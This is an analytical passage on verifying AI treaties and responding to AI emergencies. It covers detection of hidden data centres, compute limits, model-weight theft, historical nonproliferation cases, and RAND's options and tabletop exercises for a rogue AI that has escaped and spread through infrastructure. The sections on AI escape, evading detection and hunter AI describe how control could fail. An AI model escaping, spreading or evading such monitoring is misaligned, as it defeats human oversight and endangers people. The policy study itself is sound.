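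All this assumes that nobody has tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart warn that some methods for finding underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other structures. States might also put data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would expose them, which earlier work had not seriously investigated.

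Human sources could help where photographs fail, because engineers, builders and electricians all know something about a project. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have this method working in less than a year. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human spies will become more important because AI will flood other sources with false information and may make electronic communications less secure. But it warns that AI could help a country's counterintelligence service predict where foreign spies will operate. A small site also employs fewer people who might talk, and it will need even fewer if AI systems take over much of the research.

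An agency would normally combine these methods. In an invented example, satellites have a 50% chance of exposing a large secret site, power records 30% and human sources 40%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 21%, so the agency has a 79% chance of finding it. For a much smaller site, the chances might be 5%, 5% and 20%, which gives 28% overall. Both totals are too high, because a state that hides its site well from one method will probably have tried to hide it from the others too.

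### When a dangerous project needs fewer chips

Most proposed limits on AI cap the total number of calculations used to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that specify a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the strictest, which would ban training that uses more than 10^24 calculations. Another proposal would ban training above 10^25, and the other two above 10^27.

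These limits determine how small a secret project agencies would have to find. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum. A site would then reach each limit after these times:

| Total operations | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
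| 10^25 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

The strictest limits on AI would be the hardest to verify. A state would need only 1,000 chips for a month to break the strictest one, and the site might pass for a small office building. Agencies would have a good chance of noticing a state that tried to break the loosest limit within a year, because it would have to run nearly 100,000 chips in secret for most of that year.

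Governments can't set a loose limit on computing and keep it, because better algorithms let a developer achieve the same result with less. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year (an assumed rate), a project that took 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. Chips are improving too. According to Scher and Thiergart, performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year, so a secret project that needs 130 MW today would need about 13 MW in five years, close to the size at which satellite searches start to fail.

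A developer can also train a finished model further, for example to write better software or plan longer tasks. MIRI's proposed agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for this, a tenth of its limit for training a new model. According to the table, 100 chips could reach that limit in a month. An agency that watched only for very large new training runs would miss this work.

Spreading a project across several sites makes each site smaller. This used to be impractical for large models because the sites had to exchange so much data, but newer training methods require much less. The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that distributed training will lose little efficiency and that algorithms may improve rapidly. Under those assumptions, inspectors would have to check small data centres as well as large ones.

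Restrictions on research could slow the improvement in algorithms, and MIRI's agreement includes some. They are harder to check, since a new training method may be just an idea or a few pages of code, which monitoring electricity use is unlikely to reveal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared research organisations and chips. It ranks them by informal judgement, weighing effectiveness against drawbacks such as the loss of privacy, so the list shows what governments could try but is weaker evidence of what would work.

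Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searches for hidden computing will fail before other kinds of enforcement do. Even if a dangerous project needs only a thousand chips, governments can still track each one from the factory. If they track every new chip, they have to search only for hidden chips that existed when an agreement began. The chance of detection therefore depends mostly on starting early, while dangerous projects are still large and before millions more chips reach unknown owners.

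### What inspectors could check

Inspectors at a data centre can learn things that satellite images can't show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that inspectors could check the building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and use cameras to watch for anyone removing or altering chips. They could also compare power use and network traffic with what the operator says the chips are doing, and repeat part of a declared calculation to check that the result matches.

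An operator may refuse to let foreign inspectors read its files, which could contain trade secrets or military plans. To address this, Harack and colleagues propose monitoring the chips with simple devices whose only purpose is verification. A separate data centre, which both countries had inspected and trusted, would then analyse the sensitive records without exposing their contents. The foreign government might learn only that an operator had kept to the rules. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to give up their secrets.

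According to the Oxford study, governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The study rates joint systems for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as unverifiable today and "maybe" verifiable in five years. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to check, because the devices move around and armies keep them secret.

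These ratings are cautious in some ways, because the study assumes that secretive institutions will use AI and that a treaty may have to cover even their most sensitive uses. But five years may be too long if companies automate AI research sooner, and the five years begin only when governments make the effort. On the *time* assumption, the study supports preparing now, since waiting for a frightening incident may not leave agencies enough time.

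Inspections also make it easier to stop a project. Once the chips are in a monitored building, officials can cut the power to all of them from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort, but it works only if somebody controls the switch. Their analysis doesn't cover what governments should do after they detect a violation, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

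### Guarding the model weights

Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and someone who copies that file can run the model without training it. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an investigation that found neither AI companies nor existing data centres were secure enough to stop a foreign state from stealing weights.

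According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, American data centres depend on components from China, some of which Chinese agencies could compromise before delivery. This dependence would also make repairs harder after an attack. TIME reports that China could delay replacement generators and transformers, especially if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence.

Security services could help companies in ways that private guards can't, because they know how foreign spies work and often learn of an intrusion before the victim does. They could warn companies about specific threats, vet employees, inspect imported equipment and test defenses by trying to break in. But vetting takes time and may exclude talented foreign researchers. A service that guards a company's model weights is also better placed to take them for its own use, which is relevant to the *restraint* assumption.

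Stealing a model's weights would defeat much of what agencies could otherwise do, because the thief skips the large training run, which is the most visible stage of the work. Suppose an American company trains a model for months on 100,000 chips and then decides it is too dangerous to release. A foreign service that copies the weights doesn't need a site of that size. It could train the model further on 1,000 chips and reach 10^23 operations in three days. Satellite analysts would have little to look for, and it would be too late to stop the thief by blocking sales of new chips.

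If a model's weights were stolen and taken abroad, the foreign copy would still exist even if the company deleted its own or saboteurs wrecked its data centre. A pause would also lose much of its value if rivals could keep improving the stolen model while the original developer waited. Companies would therefore have to protect weights before anyone knew how dangerous they were, because a stolen copy could not be recovered later.

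### Stopping an AI that has already spread

An AI that escaped and copied itself would create the same problem even if nobody stole it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, the RAND study that Barnett cited, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do if such a system spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He assumes that the AI might affect both computers and the physical world, and might survive without human maintainers. He considers only three options, each of which the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

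The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which Delaney counted among China's most extreme options for sabotage. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads in space to create high voltages in wires on the ground, which could destroy the machines running the AI or cut off their power.

Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and there is no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse. Barnett worried about shielding, and metal siding without windows does reduce the field inside a building about tenfold. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so the United States would need roughly 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover.

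The detonations could do immense harm to people. Power grids and telephone networks might fail across whole countries when governments needed them to fight the AI. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, people could end up weaker relative to it than before. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear attack and launch their own strikes, in which case the *escalation* assumption would fail. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could be met at once.

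Shutting down the internet would instead aim to stop the AI from copying itself further or coordinating its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do this:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these operators are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes of its own.
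- The organisations that run the top level of the domain name system, which translates web names into numerical addresses, could switch it off. Nine of the twelve are American, which makes this more practical. Stored records would keep most websites reachable for about a day, however, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly.
- Governments could disconnect the cables and exchange points that link networks. There are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some traffic would continue.

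A partial shutdown could slow the AI but would not remove it from machines it had already reached. People would have to organise the removal without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, industrial equipment and the armed forces, and the harm would grow the longer it lasted.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send specialised AI against the rogue system. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both would have to break into computers and adapt to an opponent trying to stop them.

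Fighting a rogue AI with other software would probably do less damage than nuclear explosions or a global shutdown, and Vermeer thinks it relatively more likely to work. Governments could also give a hunter AI whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to rely on hacked machines for computing power. But nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and they could escape control themselves. Strict limits might cause a hunter AI to lose to a rogue AI that has none, but giving it enough freedom to win could make it a threat too. Digital vermin ideally need a way for people to switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use that switch first.

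Vermeer suggests that governments could combine the options, using hunter AI to clear machines and an internet shutdown to limit further spread, but warns that even this might fail. His study is preliminary, and he deliberately chose an extreme case. If an AI had escaped to only one group of data centres, officials could cut the power there with far less harm. A weaker AI might also be unable to find new routes around a disrupted internet.

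The United States would have more choices if it made plans with other countries in advance. Governments could then disconnect particular networks or regions quickly, with less collateral damage than a worldwide measure. For an AI that had already spread everywhere, Vermeer found no existing tool likely to be effective, and he concludes that preventing the situation is paramount. For the *means* assumption, the value of each action depends on the stage a project has reached:

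| Action | Before training | During training | After release, theft or escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and restricting chips | Strong for new chips, because few firms make them | Little effect on chips already in place | Weak, because a finished model needs few chips |
| Searching for hidden sites | Fairly strong above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, weaker if hidden | The same, but with less time to act | Weak, because copies can run at small sites |
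| Inspecting data centres | Can find undeclared chips | Could reveal banned training after some years of preparation | Can check declared sites only |
| Guarding weights | Keeps existing models from thieves who would train them further | Protects the unfinished model | Prevents further thefts but can't recover copies |
| Cutting power to a data centre | Keeps its chips idle | Stops the run at that site | Stops only the copies there |
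| Shutting down the internet | Not useful | Might interrupt a project spread across sites | Might slow the AI's spread, at great cost |
| Sending AI against a rogue AI | Not useful | Not designed for this | Might remove copies, but nobody has shown that it works |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Not a reasonable option | Not a reasonable option | Uncertain effect, vast damage and a risk of nuclear war |

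## Historical cases of states acting against dangerous technology

Since the 1940s, states have tried to stop dangerous weapons programmes by treaty, sabotage, air strikes and invasion. Security agencies took part in nearly all of these attempts, usually by finding out what another country was doing and sometimes by sabotaging its weapons programme. The people involved had incomplete information and faced real consequences, so their choices are better evidence of how governments behave than a model with assumed payoffs.

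### The offer to give up the atomic bomb

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States asked the United Nations to bring atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan. A new international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and would license the harmless ones. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an earlier version of the plan, had rejected relying on inspectors alone, because a national plant that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. Baruch added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

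The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing controls, and it wanted to keep the veto. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto in the Security Council was certain and the plan went no further.

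American leaders recognised a danger to everyone, so the *right threat* assumption partly held, but the *restraint* assumption did not. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks, and in August Congress passed a law that cut off even Britain from American atomic secrets. Stalin had ordered a crash programme a year earlier, so a more generous offer might well have failed too. This is the pattern Sears described, in which states fear a rival more than a common danger.

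American officials also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to take up to twenty years, and in mid-1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. Spies had helped by obtaining secrets from the wartime American project, as Katzke and Futerman note in AI Frontiers. They also cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. If Kennedy was right, the world was lucky to survive the failure of the Baruch Plan.

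### A weapons programme behind a treaty

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the treaty had no inspectors. Soon afterwards, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

Western agencies had some evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program. Satellites photographed suspicious buildings, and in April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government challenged this story, but some respected American scientists found it plausible, and the argument lasted thirteen years, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. An AI accident might also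 fail to settle the debate about AI.

The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American leaders complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, and teams from both countries visited several sites in 1991. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work in 1992, but outsiders never gained full access to the military laboratories.

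The *detection* assumption therefore failed for about sixteen years, against a programme much larger than a secret AI project would need to be. One reason was that a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a photograph of the building doesn't show which. Data centres are similarly ambiguous. Pasechnik could describe the work because he had supervised it, which suggests that human sources are more useful than satellites if an agency has time to wait for one. Western agencies might do better with AI engineers, who move between companies and talk to journalists, but they have less reason to expect this in China.

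### The bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel knew where the reactor was and roughly when it would start operating. It also knew that Saddam Hussein was hostile, but had to guess how he would use the reactor. Israel attacked before the reactor contained dangerous amounts of radioactive material, because a later strike could have contaminated the area.

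The raid destroyed the Osirak reactor, but its effect on Iraq's path to a bomb is still in dispute. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to use a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build nuclear weapons.

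Nobody can reliably estimate how long Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb, because that depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. If Saddam Hussein would have used it to make bombs in the 1980s, the raid may have gained Israel several years. But critics argue that the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. If they are right, Iraq was unlikely to get a bomb from Osirak anyway, and the raid gave Saddam a stronger reason to want one.

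According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor by increasing the number of scientists and the funding at the nuclear site tenfold, and by 1987 Iraq had started work on turning nuclear material into a bomb. A coalition led by the United States bombed the site again in 1991, but only because Saddam had invaded Kuwait. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the case to illustrate the "preventive war paradox", in which a military operation succeeds but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

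Supporters of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor can point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, draws lessons from that raid and from Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor. It warns that a strike can lead to sanctions and to retaliation that could grow into war, and notes that waiting sometimes allows a milder solution, as when Libya gave up its nuclear programme. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that strikes can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

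### The false alarm of 2002

After the 1991 war, UN inspectors were surprised by how extensive Iraq's hidden nuclear programme had been and how close it had come to a bomb, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Intelligence analysts had badly underestimated Saddam. A decade later they overestimated him, partly because they didn't want to underestimate him again.

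In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies' most authoritative kind of joint assessment, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies had prepared it in about three weeks. Much of the biological evidence came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story. The nuclear case relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Energy Department experts thought were for ordinary rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed about the nuclear programme, but this did not change the main conclusion.

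The government that received the assessment was already inclined to act. A RAND study for the US Air Force noted that after September 11, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they could attack. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and correctly found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States invaded in March 2003 without letting them finish. Almost 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed.

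An agency looking for rare dangers will raise many false alarms even if it is good at its job. For example, suppose an agency examines 500 AI projects, of which 5 are dangerous, and it correctly flags 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would raise about 4.5 real alarms and 25 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. Inspecting every flagged project would do little harm, but if the agency fired a missile at each one, most of its targets would be harmless.

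A false alarm can also make it harder to act on the next warning. In 2013, the British Parliament voted against military action in Syria after a real chemical attack there, and Prime Minister David Cameron said the Iraq War had poisoned public opinion.

### Sabotage and bombing in Iran

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, was a more precise attack than the Osirak raid. It infected the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while operators saw normal readings on their screens. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

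Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges during the Stuxnet attack, and officials in the Obama administration estimated that the attack delayed its nuclear programme by eighteen months to two years. Sceptics doubted the delay was that long, because Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout the attack. The software also spread to around 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, which is how researchers found it. An AI designed to sabotage a rival's systems could spread beyond its target in a similar way and be harder to remove.

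If Stuxnet did delay Iran's nuclear program, diplomats eventually made use of the extra time. In 2015, Iran agreed to close inspections and strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The sanctions probably did more than the sabotage to bring about the agreement. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran then went well beyond the limits.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. A nuclear security expert in The Quint (2025) called the campaign the first full-scale "threshold war", in which a nuclear power uses force to stop an enemy from becoming one. American bombers joined nine days later and dropped fourteen of America's heaviest conventional bombs on two underground enrichment sites. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months,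 and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

Before the strikes, inspectors had been monitoring about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Afterwards they couldn't say where all of it was, and Iran suspended its cooperation with them. In terms of the seven assumptions, the attackers gained on *means* by destroying a great deal of equipment, but lost on *detection* because they knew less than before about the most important material.

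### Drones and data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026, and the next day Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) confirms that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates, and that one landed near the third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes cut off power and started fires, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) could not confirm at the time whether Iran had aimed at the data centres, but The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* later described American data centres as Iran's targets.

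The sites hosted banking apps and other ordinary online services, and nothing suggests that Iran wanted to slow AI research. The case is therefore weak evidence that a state would attack an AI project to prevent a catastrophe, but better evidence of how fragile such a project would be. Amazon's guards and fences could keep out intruders but not drones, and more than six months later a damaged site in each country was still mostly offline. AI data centres are usually much larger, which makes them easier to hit, and they cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity.

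Iran did much less damage to Amazon as a whole. The company has data centres in 39 regions around the world, and AP found that the disruption was local and limited. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers lost data permanently. Those with copies in other regions could carry on from there. An AI company that kept copies of its model weights elsewhere would lose chips and time in such an attack but keep the model.

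The Emirates reacted much as Iraq did after Osirak. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials there have suggested putting future data centres underground and surrounding them with anti-drone defences. They want to protect business customers, but these measures would also make the data centres harder for a foreign agency to watch or attack.

### When states attack first

Two RAND researchers have tried to work out when a state would use force to stop a rival's AI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework, which the newsletter Import AI summarises in four variables:

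- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well the available forms of attack would work;
- how much those attacks would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

In 1981, nearly every factor favoured an Israeli attack on Iraq's nuclear reactor. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have been a huge change, one raid could destroy the reactor, Iraq could do little to retaliate, and the two countries were already enemies. An American or Chinese leader considering an attack on the other country's AI projects would face many targets and a nuclear-armed opponent, and couldn't be sure how much power was at stake. Unsurprisingly, Burdette and Demelash consider the absolute probability of war low. They think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect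 change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds, as an earlier version of the paper did, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM relies on the country that is behind to threaten force, but if this finding is right, the country that is ahead is more likely to attack. It would be trying to keep the technology for itself, which is a failure of *restraint*, even if its leaders described the attack as nonproliferation.

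The American nuclear monopoly is the obvious test of this pattern, and it doesn't fit neatly. Between 1945 and 1949, some American officers and public figures proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Truman never adopted the idea. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, so attacking would have been risky despite the monopoly. One case can't refute the pattern, but it shows that a leader may be tempted by a monopoly and still hold back.

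A country that is behind might also have better options than war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that China could let the United States build AGI first, steal what it could, and try to put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders who chose this course would want American laboratories to keep working, so they would do nothing to prevent the United States from losing control of its AI, though this restraint would also avoid a war.

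Import AI points out that the findings create a dilemma for anyone who briefs political leaders. Convincing leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful may lead them to prepare for it, but it may also lead them to attack.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

| | Nuclear material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Governments, or companies under strict licence | Mostly private companies |
| Commercial use | Electricity, medicine and research | Products for millions of people and businesses |
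| Copying | Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | A finished model is a file |
| Danger threshold | Measurable quantities | None that states agree on |

The lesson about delay applies less well to AI because AI can be copied. Destroying Osirak mattered because Iraq couldn't duplicate the reactor, whereas an AI developer can keep copies of its work in several countries. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but a project needs far fewer of them once training is over. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls can delay the spread of the technology but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma thinks governments will eventually have to control the other things people need to cause harm with a model. For a biological weapon, that could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA.

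Commercial use makes agreements harder. In a chapter of the same collection as Mueller's, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian systems are so similar that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI recognisable, such as by giving it distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. But an AI system that escaped its makers could just as easily be civilian, so making military AI recognisable would do little about loss of control.

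The atomic authority Baruch proposed would have dealt mainly with governments, while an AI authority would have to deal with shareholders, customers and cloud providers. Dealing with companies gives agencies some advantages, since a company can lose its licence and its engineers can resign and speak publicly, but it also means that powerful people lose money whenever an agency intervenes.

AI has no agreed threshold for danger, and this affects every other decision. International nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Proposed limits on AI training differ by a factor of 1,000, and they measure calculations, which are only a rough guide to danger. Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, argues that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack if it crosses an important military threshold, most clearly the nuclear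 one. With AI, leaders may never reach a point where action seems necessary. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* finds that uncertainty could lead leaders to attack because they fear the worst, or make them unwilling to take a great risk over a danger they can't measure.

Other lessons depend less on physics. Governments hide the kinds of facilities their enemies bomb, and they will probably hide data centres as they hid centrifuges. Inspectors on the ground were right about Iraq in 2003 when distant analysts were wrong, which is a reason to negotiate access for inspectors before a crisis. The lesson about false alarms applies even more strongly to AI, because without a threshold for what counts as dangerous, two honest analysts can disagree about whether the same model is dangerous.

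Delaying an AI project has some value, but less than delaying the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programs had. Israel wasn't racing Iraq to build the same reactor, and its safety didn't depend on solving a scientific problem while Iraq rebuilt. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese AI project and American companies carried on as before, the delay would not reduce the danger from American systems.

### Cases that nobody remembers

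Famous cases are a poor sample of what security agencies have done, because bombing raids and intelligence disasters attract books and inquiries, while a quiet success may stay secret for decades. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, tries to partly correct for this bias by also counting cases in which states considered bombing nuclear facilities but didn't. He finds that actual attacks are relatively rare.

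The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. The Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about acting together, without success. China tested a bomb in October 1964, and the disaster that some American officials feared did not follow. A study limited to countries whose nuclear programmes were attacked would omit this case and make force look more necessary than it was.

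In January 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA left for the United States with evidence of a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials used Taiwan's dependence on US protection to make it shut down the reactor involved, and the programme ended within months without military force. This is probably the best example of intelligence stopping a dangerous project early, but it relied on a well-placed informant and a government that was in no position to refuse. The American government might have similar leverage over an ally or a company on its own soil, but not over China.

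The record also has a survivorship bias, because if agencies had failed to prevent the end of civilisation, nobody would be left to study the failure. Good outcomes can also follow from bad gambles, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

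## Crisis exercises and expert panels

Until 2026, officials had no real emergency involving uncontrolled AI to learn from, so researchers ran tabletop exercises for them, in which players take the roles of decision-makers and discuss how to respond to an imaginary crisis. RAND calls its version "The Day After". RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* says that RAND used the method to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems. Girven, who works on RAND's newer series about AGI, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

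### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one game, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The format suits 10 to 16 players. In these runs, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion.

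In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the equipment that controls water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

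| Players' background | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

RAND invited officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, including former deputy secretaries. But only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of them were in the last run. The third run had one official and nine junior analysts, so it is weak evidence of what people with government experience would do. The most reliable findings are therefore those that came up in all four runs, including the one made up entirely of officials.

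### A different response for each suspect

In every run, players spent much of the first turn trying to work out who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

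A wrong guess could therefore be disastrous. Officials who blamed China for something an AI had done would be preparing for war with a government whose help they urgently needed, while the AI kept spreading. If the *right threat* assumption failed in this way, the *escalation* assumption would fail too. Players also said they would favour more aggressive action if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. Real officials would probably feel that pressure most in the first few days, when they knew least.

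Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps might give investigators more time without provoking anyone.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran another exercise that combined the same suspicions. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference, according to IST's *Responding to the Unknown*.

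RAND's second turn removes this uncertainty by telling players that AI agents were to blame. Real investigators might disagree for years, as scientists did about the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. Once they were told, players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance. This is encouraging evidence for the *right threat* assumption, because it suggests that people who begin by suspecting China can change their minds quickly if they trust the evidence.

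### Missing plans and tools

Many players thought the United States lacked the capabilities to deal with the attack. They thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as widely as in the scenario. They also knew of no plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down.

All four groups wanted to switch off infected machines, but they didn't know which were most at risk or whether the government could arrange a shutdown. The government would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and operated the machines. Players also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of it, so they started with the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines as critical.

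The players also wanted to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, the most destructive option that Vermeer studied for RAND. In one run, players realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephones and networks they would need to organise an attack.

Players in two runs worried about the public and disagreed about what to ask of it. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. In every run, at least some players wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. A government that followed this advice might respond to a loss-of-control disaster by speeding up parts of AI development.

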